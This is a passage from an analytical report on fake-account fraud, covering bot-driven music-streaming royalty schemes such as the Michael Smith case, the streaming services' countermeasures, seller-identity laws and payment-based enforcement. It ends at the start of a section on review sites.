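Faking plays on a music-streaming service can make money, unlike faking sales on Steam, which loses money because Valve keeps 30% of whatever the operator spends on their own game. A streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten plays as for ten thousand. An operator can therefore upload tracks from some accounts, play them from others, and collect royalties on the plays.

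Most musicians can't upload directly to Spotify, the largest streaming service, or to its rivals. They use a distributor, which delivers tracks to many services and passes back the royalties in exchange for a yearly fee or a share of the income. Someone faking listens therefore has uploading accounts with the distributor and listening accounts with the service, so neither company has records of the whole scheme.

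### Taking out more than you pay in

A streaming service typically puts a share of its revenue into a pool each month and divides the pool among tracks by number of plays. The law firm Venable (2026) says this makes streaming especially vulnerable, because fake plays divert money from real musicians.

Suppose 100 accounts each pay $10 a month, and $7 from each goes into the royalty pool, making $700. Ninety-nine belong to people who each play 1,000 tracks a month. The other is run by a bot that plays 636 tracks a day, or about 19,000 a month. The bot makes 16% of all plays, so its owner's tracks collect $113, although its subscription added only $7 to the pool. The musicians the 99 people listened to share $587 instead of the $693 those people's subscriptions added.

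According to AI Musicpreneur, a site about AI in music, the North Carolina musician Michael Smith had 1,040 bot accounts that each made about 636 plays a day and together brought in an estimated $1.2 million a year. That is about 661,000 plays a day, or 241 million a year, at half a cent each.

If all those plays went to one song, it would look like a worldwide hit by an unknown artist. The Washington Times (2026) reports prosecutors' explanation that Smith made hundreds of thousands of tracks because services would have noticed such heavy play of a single song. The table shows what spreading the plays does, and what it would cost if each track took only $50 to record:

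| Number of tracks | Plays per track each day | Plays per track each year | Recording cost at $50 a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 661,440 | 241 million | $50 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 24,143 | $500,000 |
| 200,000 | 3.3 | 1,207 | $10 million |

A track with three plays a day looks like any obscure song with a few fans. Even at $50 each, recording 200,000 such tracks would have cost $10 million, more than eight years of income from the scheme. With AI, the cost is close to zero. At 10,000 songs a month, which AI Musicpreneur gives as Smith's maximum, collecting 200,000 would take 20 months.

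The listening accounts are now the main expense. If each subscription costs $12 a month, 1,040 of them cost about $150,000 a year, an eighth of the income. The phone codes for opening them cost only around ten cents each.

Spreading fake plays across many tracks makes the tracks harder to spot, but the accounts still stand out. An account that makes 636 plays a day must start a new track every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. The operator could use more accounts and have each play less, but at half a cent a play, an account needs 2,400 plays a month, or 80 a day, to cover a $12 subscription. If a service stopped counting an account's plays toward royalties at that point, full-price accounts would no longer be profitable for the operator. Few real listeners would reach the limit, and those who did could keep listening. Stolen accounts and discounted family plans would still be profitable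 because they cost the operator less.

A service could also divide each subscriber's $7 only among the tracks that subscriber played. The bot in the example could then never take out more than the $7 it put in, and opening more accounts wouldn't help. The tea protocol didn't limit the total that a group of fake identities could collect. The drawback of dividing royalties this way is that it changes every musician's income, including that of honest musicians whose fans listen a lot.

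### The prosecution of Michael Smith

Smith's scheme ran from 2017 to 2024 and collected royalties from Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that it used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, so the figure of 1,040 accounts probably covers only one stage. In March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* describes the case as reportedly the first US criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

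A judge sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, but the music industry welcomed the sentence (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

The case mainly shows how much delay can cost. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned that October that it would pull the releases. Smith replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy", but an honest musician would say the same. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit organisation that handles some US songwriting royalties, halted payments in early 2023. If the scheme earned a steady $1.2 million a year,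 it made close to $6 million in the nearly five years between the first flag and the halt.

The conviction came eight years after that first flag. Forfeiture and prison can strongly deter someone who expects prosecutors to identify them. An operator using borrowed identities in another country may not expect that, so how soon the royalties stop matters more to them.

### Deezer's count of AI-made tracks

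Deezer, a French streaming service, has run its own AI detector on incoming music since January 2025 and publishes the results every few months. The figures below come from its releases, including Deezer (2025) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, the UN's intellectual-property agency WIPO and TechCentral.ie (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

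| Month | Fully AI-made tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of non-AI tracks barely changed between April 2025 and April 2026, so the AI-made music added to what people were already uploading. Some musicians may have switched to AI while others took their place, but there is no sign of a general exit like the one Goldberg and Lam found among sellers of non-AI images.

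In October 2026, the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still put the daily figure at "nearly 90,000". Growth may have stopped, or Deezer may have repeated its June figure. The release also gives a total of 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had counted 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or almost 118,000 a day, well above any daily figure it has published. The total may include older uploads that Deezer identified as AI tracks when its detector improved, as well as new deliveries.

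All these numbers depend on the detector. Deezer says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, but nobody can count the tracks from models it fails to recognise. Afchar and colleagues warned about such models when they reported the same 99.8% accuracy. A better detector would also raise the count even if uploads stayed the same.

Still, the defence relies more on content detection in music than in any of the earlier cases. The detector looks for artefacts, traces in the sound that people usually can't hear and that differ from one AI model to another. Much of the AI-made music comes from a few popular generators, such as Suno and Udio, so a detector that learns their traces can catch much of it. Deezer's penalty for flagged music is also fairly mild. It labels the album and leaves the track out of recommendations, but the track stays available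 and can earn royalties from genuine plays.

### How much of it is fraud?

Fully AI-made tracks get 1% to 3% of all plays on Deezer. The company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. In November 2025 it had put AI tracks at 0.5% of plays and judged up to 70% of those fraudulent.

These percentages imply that most fake plays went to other music. If AI tracks get 3% of plays and 85% of those are fake, fake plays of AI tracks make up about 2.6% of all plays, or roughly a third of the 8% that are fake overall. If AI tracks get 1% of plays, they account for about a tenth of the fake ones. The percentages don't cover exactly the same periods, and some of the other tracks may be AI-made music that the detector missed. But a service that refused all detected AI music would probably still have most of its fake plays.

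Deezer also says it is evident that people upload AI tracks mainly for fraud. The 85% figure doesn't establish this, because it is a share of plays, and bots can play a few tracks many times. Suppose hobbyists upload 90 AI-made tracks, and each gets 10 plays from friends. An operator uploads 10 more and has bots play each one 510 times. The bots then make 5,100 of the 6,000 plays, or 85%, although only 10% of the tracks were uploaded for fraud.

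Many uploaders seem to be real people. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks that had been used for fraud or had not been played for at least six months. A track that nobody plays earns a fraudster nothing, so the unplayed tracks probably include many abandoned experiments, though an operator might keep some tracks in reserve. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day. These are voluntary notes in which musicians state how they used AI, and an operator trying to avoid attention has little reason to send one.

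Smith's 10,000 songs a month come to about 330 a day, so it would take around 270 operators of that size to supply Deezer's 90,000 a day. That many could exist worldwide. As with books and apps, counting the payees behind the tracks would help settle the question, as would knowing the share of AI tracks that have ever had a fake play.

Some people do listen to AI-made music. In October 2026, nearly 57% of over 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. One track among hundreds was enough to be counted, and most people surveyed thought they had none. But the finding suggests that the share of genuine plays on Deezer is tiny partly because Deezer chose not to recommend AI music.

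### Taking away the payout

The most direct defence is to remove fake plays before dividing the royalty pool, as Deezer does whenever it detects manipulation. An operator caught this way loses only the subscription fees. In the example above, fees are an eighth of the income, so the scheme stays profitable until the service catches about seven in eight fake plays.

Since 2024 Spotify has also paid nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Spotify describes this threshold as a defence against people making money from AI-generated tracks. It works well against people who flood the service with tracks but don't use bots to play them. Someone who uploads a million tracks and waits for stray listeners might get 50 plays a year on each. At half a cent a play, those would be worth $250,000 a year,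 but the threshold means the uploader gets nothing.

Bots can easily pass the threshold, because 1,000 plays a year is fewer than three a day. Smith's 1,040 accounts could have lifted about 241,000 tracks above it. The rule does stop an operator from earning royalties by spreading the same plays evenly over a million tracks, since each would get only 241. When Spotify announced the threshold, it said a track would also need a minimum number of different listeners, which it keeps secret. An operator therefore needs enough listening accounts to reach that minimum, though a thousand would presumably suffice.

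The third defence is a charge. Since 2024 Spotify has billed labels and distributors for each track on which it finds flagrant artificial streaming. Take a charge of $10 a track, roughly what distributors reported when it began. If a track gets n fake plays a year and the service has a probability p of catching it, faking is worthwhile, before the cost of the listening accounts, when

0.005n(1 − p) > 10p.

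A track with 10,000 plays earns $50, so faking them is profitable unless the service catches more than about 83% of such tracks. With 1,000 plays, a track earns $5, and faking stops being profitable once the service catches a third. Spreading plays thinly makes each track harder to catch, but it also means paying the charge on many more tracks, a cost that neither the threshold nor the removal of fake plays imposes.

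### Making the distributor responsible

Spotify bills the distributor, which has to recover the money from its customer. Suppose a distributor charges $25 a year for unlimited uploads, and one customer's 1,000 tracks all have fake plays. At $10 per track, the bill is $10,000, or 400 years of that customer's fees. The customer may have used a borrowed identity and an empty bank account, so the distributor could end up paying.

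Before the charge, a distributor that took a share of royalties could profit from fake plays. Now it has a reason to check who its customers are, limit how much they upload and hold their royalties until the streaming service has had time to report fake plays. The distributor is well placed to do this because it has each customer's name, payment details and full upload history, while the service receives tracks from thousands of customers in one delivery and may know only the artist names. The distributor also pays the musician, so it can tie identity checks (KYC) to payouts.

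An upload limit would matter more here than at a bookseller. With unlimited uploads, an operator needs only one distributor account to release 200,000 tracks. With a limit of 100 tracks a year per account, the operator would need 2,000 accounts to release the same catalogue in a year, and would have to collect money through all of them. A few honest customers, such as small labels and composers of background music, would need exceptions.

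Operators of fake accounts can get around a distributor's ban by moving to a competitor with looser checks. Charging distributors for fake plays makes loose checks more expensive, but the charges apply only to plays that the streaming service catches. Distributors could share lists of banned customers, but an honest musician listed by mistake would then be shut out everywhere.

Services also influence what distributors accept. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, says Apple Music and Amazon Music focus on this stage, requiring detailed labelling and legal proof that the owners of an AI model's training music consented. A fraudster can leave AI off the label, so these requirements address copyright more than fake listening.

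### What changed in 2026

On 20 October 2026 Spotify said it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" and taken more than 50 million out of its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Spotify had already reported, in a 2025 policy post, removing more than 75 million unwanted tracks in the preceding year, so it may have removed a similar number again or repeated the old total. Many of the 50 million tracks taken out of recommendations are still in the catalogue.

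Spotify told users that no single signal is enough to identify spam, and that AI detection "has limitations". It combines the results of several detectors with listeners' behaviour, track metadata and upload patterns. It also looks for duplicates, suspicious networks of playlists and artificially short tracks. Short tracks are useful to fraudsters because Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds. A bot can play about 2,800 31-second tracks a day, more than four times as many as each of Smith's accounts played.

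In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. Fortune (2026) describes the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose music became popular in 2025 alongside AI-generated photos of its imaginary members. Artists can declare a persona themselves, and Spotify's reviewers look for others, starting with profiles that have reached a certain audience size. Artists can appeal. By October thousands of profiles had the badge.

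This rule applies at the account level, because the badge depends on who the artist appears to be, whether the music is human or machine-made. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend AI Personas to people who don't follow them. That hurts a flooder who needs real listeners, but bots can play a track without a recommendation. The reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated identities, so an operator might also avoid the badge by using a drawing or a logo. An operator whose 500 artist names have a few plays each could avoid review entirely, because each name could fall below the audience minimum.

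Spotify also uses a "Verified by Spotify" mark to show listeners that an artist is a real person. Hundreds of thousands of profiles have the mark, and Spotify says they cover more than 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for. Many small musicians don't have it, but lacking the mark hurts them less than an AI badge would.

YouTube went further on 4 December 2026. Flynn reports that it will exclude fully AI-generated music from payments out of subscription revenue, though such music can still earn money from advertising. Tidal, a smaller service that had already stopped paying royalties on it, will ban it from 9 December. A fully AI-made track now faces quite different treatment depending on the service:

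| Service | Recommended to listeners? | Paid for genuine plays? | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | No | Yes | If used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Not if it is spam or by an AI Persona | Yes, above 1,000 plays a year | If Spotify considers it spam or impersonation |
| YouTube | Less often if low-quality | Only from advertising | Not for being AI-made |
| Tidal | No | No | Yes, from 9 December 2026 |

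YouTube's rule reduces the income from every AI-made track, whoever uploaded it, so it works without tying accounts to people. But it also takes subscription income from somebody whose AI-made song has a million real fans, and it does nothing about bots that play human-made or partly human music. Waleed Diab, a YouTube executive, told Flynn that musicians who use AI to assist their creativity can still earn money. So an operator has a reason to add just enough human work to each track to qualify, and these borderline tracks are the hardest to classify with a detector.

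A wrong verdict also does more harm at YouTube and Tidal than at Deezer. A human track wrongly flagged as AI loses recommendations at Deezer, but it would lose its share of subscription revenue at YouTube and its place in the catalogue at Tidal.

### Fake songs on real artists' pages

Some uploaders use an established artist's reputation instead of building one for a new artist. When a distributor delivers a track, it names the artist, and the service has to match that name to an existing profile. A wrong name, whether accidental or deliberate, can put a stranger's song on a well-known musician's page. The song then reaches that musician's followers and benefits from years of listening history.

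This is the opposite of a Sybil attack, because the operator borrows one established name instead of inventing many new ones. Low limits on newcomers would make such a name more valuable, as with established accounts at a stock-image agency.

Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* describes work with distributors to stop these deliveries at the source and a faster process for musicians to report a "mismatch", even before the song comes out. A newer tool, Artist Profile Protection, lets artists approve releases before the music appears on their page. McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify plans to open the tool to all artists by the end of 2026.

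Approval works better than detection here because the artist knows for certain which songs are theirs, whether or not a fake is AI-made and however good it sounds. The main drawbacks are that each release needs an extra step and that musicians who miss a request may delay their own records. If an artist has died or no longer checks the account, a label or relative has to refuse the fakes for them.

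YouTube's new tool searches for AI imitations of an artist's singing voice, and the artist can ask for the song to be removed or leave it up. Unlike profile approval, this requires judging the content, since some human singers also sound like famous ones.

### What small musicians lose

The 1,000-play threshold takes very little from any one track. At half a cent a play, 999 plays are worth just under $5 a year. A musician with an album of 12 songs that get 900 plays each loses $54. When Spotify announced the rule, it argued that such small sums often never reached musicians because distributors set a minimum for withdrawals. The withheld money goes to tracks above the threshold.

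The rule treats equally popular musicians differently, though. Someone with ten songs at 900 plays each earns nothing, while someone with one song at 9,000 plays earns $45. Counting plays across all of a musician's songs would be fairer, but a fraudster with 200,000 tracks under one name would then pass easily. Spotify would have to know how many real people were behind the names, and distributors hold most of that information.

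Wrongful removal costs far more than $54. Musicians can't control who plays their songs. WIPO describes companies that present bots as a legitimate way for musicians to grow their brand, so a beginner may pay for "promotion" without realising that the listeners are fake. An operator can also mix real songs into a bot's playlist to make its listening look natural, and a rival could buy fake plays to trigger a removal. In all three cases, the fake plays are evidence of fraud, but the musician isn't running the fake accounts.

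The distributor has little reason to investigate. If a musician pays $25 a year and each flagged track costs the distributor $10, an hour of staff time can cost more than the customer is worth. Closing the account is cheaper and removes the risk of further charges. The charges that make distributors look harder for fraud therefore also make them less careful with small customers who may be innocent.

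A service can avoid much of this harm by removing the fake plays and leaving the track up. The musician then loses only the royalties from fake plays, and the operator earns nothing from them. The service could charge the distributor only when several tracks from the same account show the pattern, since a beginner with one song on a bad playlist looks different from an account with thousands of songs all played by the same thousand listeners.

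False AI flags are a smaller problem at Deezer's stated error rate, which is fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks. About 95,000 human tracks arrive each day, so Deezer would wrongly flag at most nine or ten a day, or about 3,500 a year. That is few compared with the millions of AI tracks it labels, but a musician who makes unusual electronic music may be flagged repeatedly.

The services announce how many tracks they have removed but not how many they removed by mistake, so their figures can't be compared with Apple's figures on appeals. If 1% of Spotify's 75 million removals were wrong, it would have removed 750,000 legitimate tracks. If the services published the number of appeals, the share that succeeded and the time each took, readers could tell whether the real figure is close to that.

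## Seller-identity laws and control through payments

Most of the operators described so far have to collect money at some point. They can buy a phone code for a few cents, but to receive royalties they usually need a bank account and a tax number. Both are harder to get in bulk, because banks check their customers and tax offices normally give each person one number. A marketplace that asks for them benefits from checks that others have already done.

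A tax number identifies a seller more reliably than a bank account does. One person can open accounts at a dozen banks, so two bank accounts may well have the same owner. To get a second tax number, a person generally has to register a company or use someone else's identity.

### The banks behind email spam

The best evidence for attacking payments comes from email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the websites and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. These sites used 69,000 domains but belonged to only 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission.

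The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer's records showed which bank was collecting the money. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and just 13 banks received the payments. Three of those 13 handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. That figure assumes that all sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test orders supported with two exceptions.

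Spammers could replace a blocked web domain for under a dollar, but a new merchant account, which lets a shop accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. When Levchenko and colleagues continued their test purchases for another four months, they found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to their list. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks on such a list. Investigators could update it with a few test purchases, faster than the shops could find new banks.

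### What happened when payment was cut off

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit, trace the merchant account and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) obtained data on about 170 of these complaints. They also tracked 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes for two years, using 429 successful orders processed through 30 banks.

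Merchant accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened to the next orders from the same programme once an account had gone out of use, with or without a complaint:

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

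Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks. Overall, programmes that drew complaints were about as likely to stop taking payments as those that didn't. Among software programmes, however, 38% stopped after a complaint and 18% stopped without one. The sample is small, with complaints against only 16 software accounts, but messages from the sellers support the finding. One programme announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all the counterfeit-software programmes had shut.

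McCoy and colleagues attribute one software manufacturer's success to persistence. It complained about every programme and then about each new account the programmes opened, so banks had little reason to accept them as customers. Complaints about pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies mostly kept operating.

Changing banks was still expensive. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly withheld 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days, so a programme that lost its account could lose over $1 million. A test purchase cost the investigators a few tens of dollars.

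The sellers adapted too. Some removed the complaining company's products and went on selling counterfeits of other brands. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% were disguised as other purchases, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through a car-rental agency in Spain. Some pharmacies began asking customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

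Google (2015) said it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying everything that bulk registration required. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that cutting off payments could also limit services that take websites offline for a fee.

### Why a marketplace's position is different

Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for nearly all the spam-advertised goods they studied. Spam shops had to accept cards from the public, and few banks would let them. Book royalties have no such bottleneck, because someone running fake accounts on a content marketplace only has to receive money, and almost any bank account can do that.

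A marketplace, on the other hand, doesn't need test purchases or a card network's help, because it makes the payments itself. If it finds the operator before paying them, it can hold the money, as Amazon does with unpaid royalties.

Payment intermediaries can make it harder to link sellers through their payouts. Payoneer and Wise, for example, can give one customer separate account numbers for dollars, euros and pounds. Three sellers' payouts may then look unrelated even though they end up in the same balance. The marketplace may not know who the customer is, although the intermediary does.

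Money mules are people who let somebody else receive money through their bank accounts, often for a cut. Mules existed long before 2012, but they are more useful to a flooder than to a spam shop, because a spam shop needed a merchant account. A mule's name and documents are real, so the account passes the payout check. The flooder has to recruit and pay each mule, and trust them not to keep the money.

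McCoy and colleagues saw software sellers try Bitcoin without success, because customers wanted to pay by card. Ransomware gangs have since collected large sums in it. If a marketplace pays only into verified bank accounts, cryptocurrency helps a flooder only to move the money afterwards. But a scheme that pays tokens straight to a digital wallet, as tea planned to, gives up the control that verified accounts provide, because anyone can create wallets for free.

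### What the laws require

Three laws now require online marketplaces to collect identity and payment details from sellers. They were written mainly to address counterfeit goods, consumer rights and tax, and they fit content marketplaces unevenly.

| | INFORM Consumers Act (US) | Digital Services Act, Article 30 (EU) | DAC7 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | At least 200 sales and $5,000 in 12 months | All traders selling to EU consumers | EU residents, except the smallest sellers of goods |
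| Payment details | Bank account number, or payee's name if there is no account | Payment account | Account identifier, if available |
| Who sees seller details | Buyers, once sales reach $20,000 a year | Buyers | Tax authorities |
| Digital content | No | Yes, if the buyer's contract is with the seller | Probably not, if ready-made |

The INFORM Consumers Act took effect in June 2023. Under the text published by FindLaw, a marketplace has 10 days to collect details from a seller who passes both thresholds, and another 10 to verify them. It must collect the bank details, a tax number, a working email address and a phone number, along with a name from individuals or an official document from companies. If a seller doesn't respond, the marketplace must send a notice, wait up to 10 days and then suspend sales. Sellers must confirm their details every year.

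Sellers with $20,000 or more in annual sales must also show buyers a name, a physical address and a way to contact them. The name can be their trading name. Sellers who work from home can ask the marketplace to show only their state and country.

The Act does not cover most of the content in the earlier cases. According to guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it covers "tangible personal property", which excludes ebooks, apps, songs and image licences. It can apply to an Etsy seller of printed mugs but not to someone selling the same design as a download.

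Article 30 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) has no sales threshold. Before a trader can sell, the platform must obtain their name, address, phone number, email address, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. It must also obtain any company registration number and a promise to sell only what EU law allows. The platform must make its best efforts to check this information, for instance against official databases. Buyers can see the contact details, registration number and promise, but not the identity document or payment account details.

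The rule applies to digital products as well as physical ones, but only on platforms where consumers make contracts with traders. It would not normally cover musicians on a subscription service, because their listeners have a contract with the service. Small platforms are exempt.

DAC7, an EU directive, requires platforms to report sellers' income, tax numbers and account identifiers to tax authorities each year. It exempts people who make fewer than 30 sales of goods a year totalling no more than €2,000. If a seller hasn't provided the required information after two reminders and 60 days, the platform must close the account or withhold payment.

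The DAC7 directive covers goods, rentals and personal services, meaning work done at a customer's request. A commissioned illustration could count, but a ready-made stock image probably doesn't. Where DAC7 applies, tax authorities can see when the same tax number appears on several platforms, which no single marketplace can. However, they use this to find undeclared income and don't routinely tell marketplaces which sellers share an owner.

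### Enforcement so far

The first INFORM case came more than two years after the Act took effect. In September 2025 the FTC settled with Whaleco, which runs the shopping site Temu. According to Reed Smith's *FTC enforcement action against Temu underscores importance of INFORM Consumers Act*, the FTC alleged that Temu had failed to disclose sellers' identities clearly or give buyers a proper way to report suspicious activity. Because the allegations concerned disclosure and reporting, the case is little evidence of how well marketplaces check bank accounts and tax numbers.

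*The FTC's First INFORM Consumers Act Penalty* (Thrift, 2026) reports that Whaleco, which operates Temu, agreed to pay $2 million. The FTC's guidance gives a maximum of $50,120 per violation, so the penalty, which is small for a site of Temu's size, equals the maximum for about 40 violations.

In June 2025, the European Commission legally bound the shopping site AliExpress to commitments it had made, including some on tracing its traders. However, the most visible effect of Article 30 came from a company trying to comply with it.

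### 135,000 apps leave the EU store

Apple required developers to declare whether they were traders, and traders had to supply an address, phone number and email address for the app's page. The deadline for existing apps was 17 February 2025. Apple then removed apps from its stores in all 27 EU countries if their developers had not declared whether they were traders, until they did so.

The research firm Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removed apps within days, according to ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025). Paddle, a payments company, later put the total at over 137,000, which is about 6% of the 2.17 million apps worldwide listed in Apple's report for 2025. The same report gives 166,899 removed apps for the year, but 98% of those were removed for fraud or in a clean-up of outdated apps, so Apple's count can't include the EU removals.

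The number of removals is a poor measure of how many bad sellers the rule caught. Many of the apps may have been abandoned, with nobody left to fill in the form. Others belonged to people who misunderstood the rule or refused to comply. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the reasons, or a count of how many apps came back.

A dishonest developer could also avoid showing contact details by falsely claiming not to be a trader. Tsai (2025), in *App Store Trader Status Deadline*, quotes the app developers Mysk, who said that many shady apps had stayed on the store without showing contact details, even though they made money in the EU.

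### Publishing a home address

Small developers objected most to making their contact details public. Many work from home and have no business address or second phone number. Some said they would rather leave the EU market than publish where they live, according to heise online's *Missing retailer information*. A self-published author commenting on Tsai's post was pulling all their books from Apple's bookshop for the same reason.

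Readers of MacRumors' *Apps That Didn't Add 'Trader' Contact Info in the EU Removed* (2025) replied that a PO box and a separate phone number were cheap, and that customers should know whom they were buying from. That is a fair point for a business with regular income, but even a cheap PO box could use up everything a developer earns from an app that makes $50 a year.

The INFORM Act handles this better by requiring no disclosure to buyers until a seller reaches $20,000 in annual revenue, and then letting people who work from home hide their street address. The marketplace still has the full details, which are all it needs to find someone running several accounts. Publishing them helps buyers with complaints but doesn't help the marketplace find these sellers.

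The checks have also held up developers who complied. In July 2026, one reported in *App approved but blocked in all 27 EU countries for 2 weeks* (2026) that their app was still unavailable across the EU, although their bank account, tax forms and trader declaration were all in order. *DSA Trader Status "In Review" for 6 Days* (2026) describes how a developer in Germany had a football-prediction game stuck in review just before the World Cup.

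Updating old details can be just as risky. Tsai (2026), in *EU Trader Status PSA*, passes on a developer's warning that changing them sends the account back into review and removes its apps from every EU store, reportedly for up to two months. Developers who have moved therefore have a good reason to leave their old address on file, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

These are individual complaints, and there is no public count of such delays. But in the year that included the mass removal, Apple received only 48 formal complaints from EU developers.

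### Ways around a payment check

An operator can stay below the INFORM Act's sales thresholds by splitting sales between accounts. Someone making $100,000 a year from printed mugs could use 21 accounts, each earning less than $5,000, and the Act would apply to none of them. The junk-content account in the earlier model earned only $21 in its lifetime. The FTC's guidance for sellers describes the Act as "a floor, not a ceiling", so a marketplace can ask for the details the Act requires before the first payout, however small.

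The second gap is larger, because a payment check can't stop accounts whose owners never ask for a payout, such as accounts used to release password-stealing apps or play songs with bots.

The INFORM Act also lets a payment processor hold a seller's bank details if the marketplace can get them within three business days. So a marketplace could comply without ever having them in the system where it looks for linked accounts.

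Finally, the Act prohibits marketplaces from using data collected solely to comply with it for any other purpose. A marketplace that needs bank account numbers to pay its sellers has a separate reason to hold them, but it may not be able to use extra documents it collects only because of the Act to look for linked accounts.

### Finding one operator behind many payouts

A marketplace can look for linked accounts by grouping those that share a bank account number or tax number. If accounts A and B use the same bank account, and B and C have the same tax number, all three go into one group. This can uncover an operator who never used the same detail on every account.

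Linking accounts by shared bank or tax details can also group strangers together. A woman may share a bank account with her brother, who shares a company tax number with his business partner. She would then be grouped with the partner, whom she may never have met. The evidence that one person controls all the linked accounts gets weaker as the chain gets longer.

Two sellers that share a merchant account may have the same owner, or they may only have hired the same payment processor. In *Priceless*, two pharmacy programmes, Rx-Partners and Stimul-cash, used the same merchant accounts throughout the study because they had the same owners. Many software programmes also shared accounts in early 2011 but used different ones at other times, which suggests that they shared only a processor. A third pharmacy programme, OXOPharm, shared accounts with the first two, and McCoy and colleagues couldn't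 tell which explanation applied. A match that persists when both sellers change banks is therefore much stronger evidence of common ownership than a temporary one.

Suppose a marketplace has a million paid accounts. 10,000 honest couples have two seller accounts per couple, both paid into a joint bank account. Flooders have 5,000 seller accounts and use one bank account for every 50 of them. If the marketplace closed every seller account that shared bank details with another, it would close 25,000, and 80% of them would belong to honest people. If it checked only bank accounts shared by ten or more seller accounts, it would find all the flooders' accounts and none of the couples'.

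The flooders would then spread their payouts more thinly. Say each borrowed bank account costs them $200:

| Seller accounts per bank account | Bank accounts needed for 5,000 sellers | Cost per seller account |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | $4 |
| 9 | 556 | $22 |
| 2 | 2,500 | $100 |

At $21 of income per seller account, flooding is profitable in the first row and loses money in the other two. The marketplace can make flooding unprofitable without catching every shared bank account, by limiting each one to too few sellers to cover its cost. The $200 price is invented, and if mules charged $50, a limit of nine sellers per bank account would be far too high.

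Any such limit will catch some honest businesses. A small press may collect royalties for thirty authors, and an agent may do the same for clients who have never met. An intermediary that pays many sellers from one pooled account can make thousands of strangers look like a single operator. The marketplace has to recognise these cases in advance or make it easy for people to explain them.

A marketplace can also take milder steps than closing accounts, which on Amazon's book service would make an author lose their whole catalogue. One option is to make everyone in a group share a single upload limit. A couple who each write one book a year wouldn't notice the limit, while an operator with 50 accounts could upload no more than someone with one. Another option is to hold the next payout until each account holder joins a short video call. The couple could both do this, but the operator would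 have to find 50 people willing to take part.

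## Review sites: fake reviewers who are paid elsewhere

Review sites can't penalize fake reviewers by withholding payouts, because the sites don't pay reviewers. The business that wants the review pays them, through PayPal or another channel the site can't see. The site can still close the reviewer's account.

Upload limits don't help much either. Suppose a new book has ten reviews averaging 3.5 stars, and its author wants to add ten fake five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.25. If the site accepts one review of a book from each account, the author needs ten accounts that each post once. At about 12 cents per Amazon phone code, the codes cost $1.20. A cap of two reviews a week per account would slow down somebody using the same ten accounts for dozens of clients, but it wouldn't protect buyers of this book.

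Sites can still ask for proof of purchase, check an account's history, or punish the business that benefits. The evidence is best for proof of purchase.

### The same hotels on two sites

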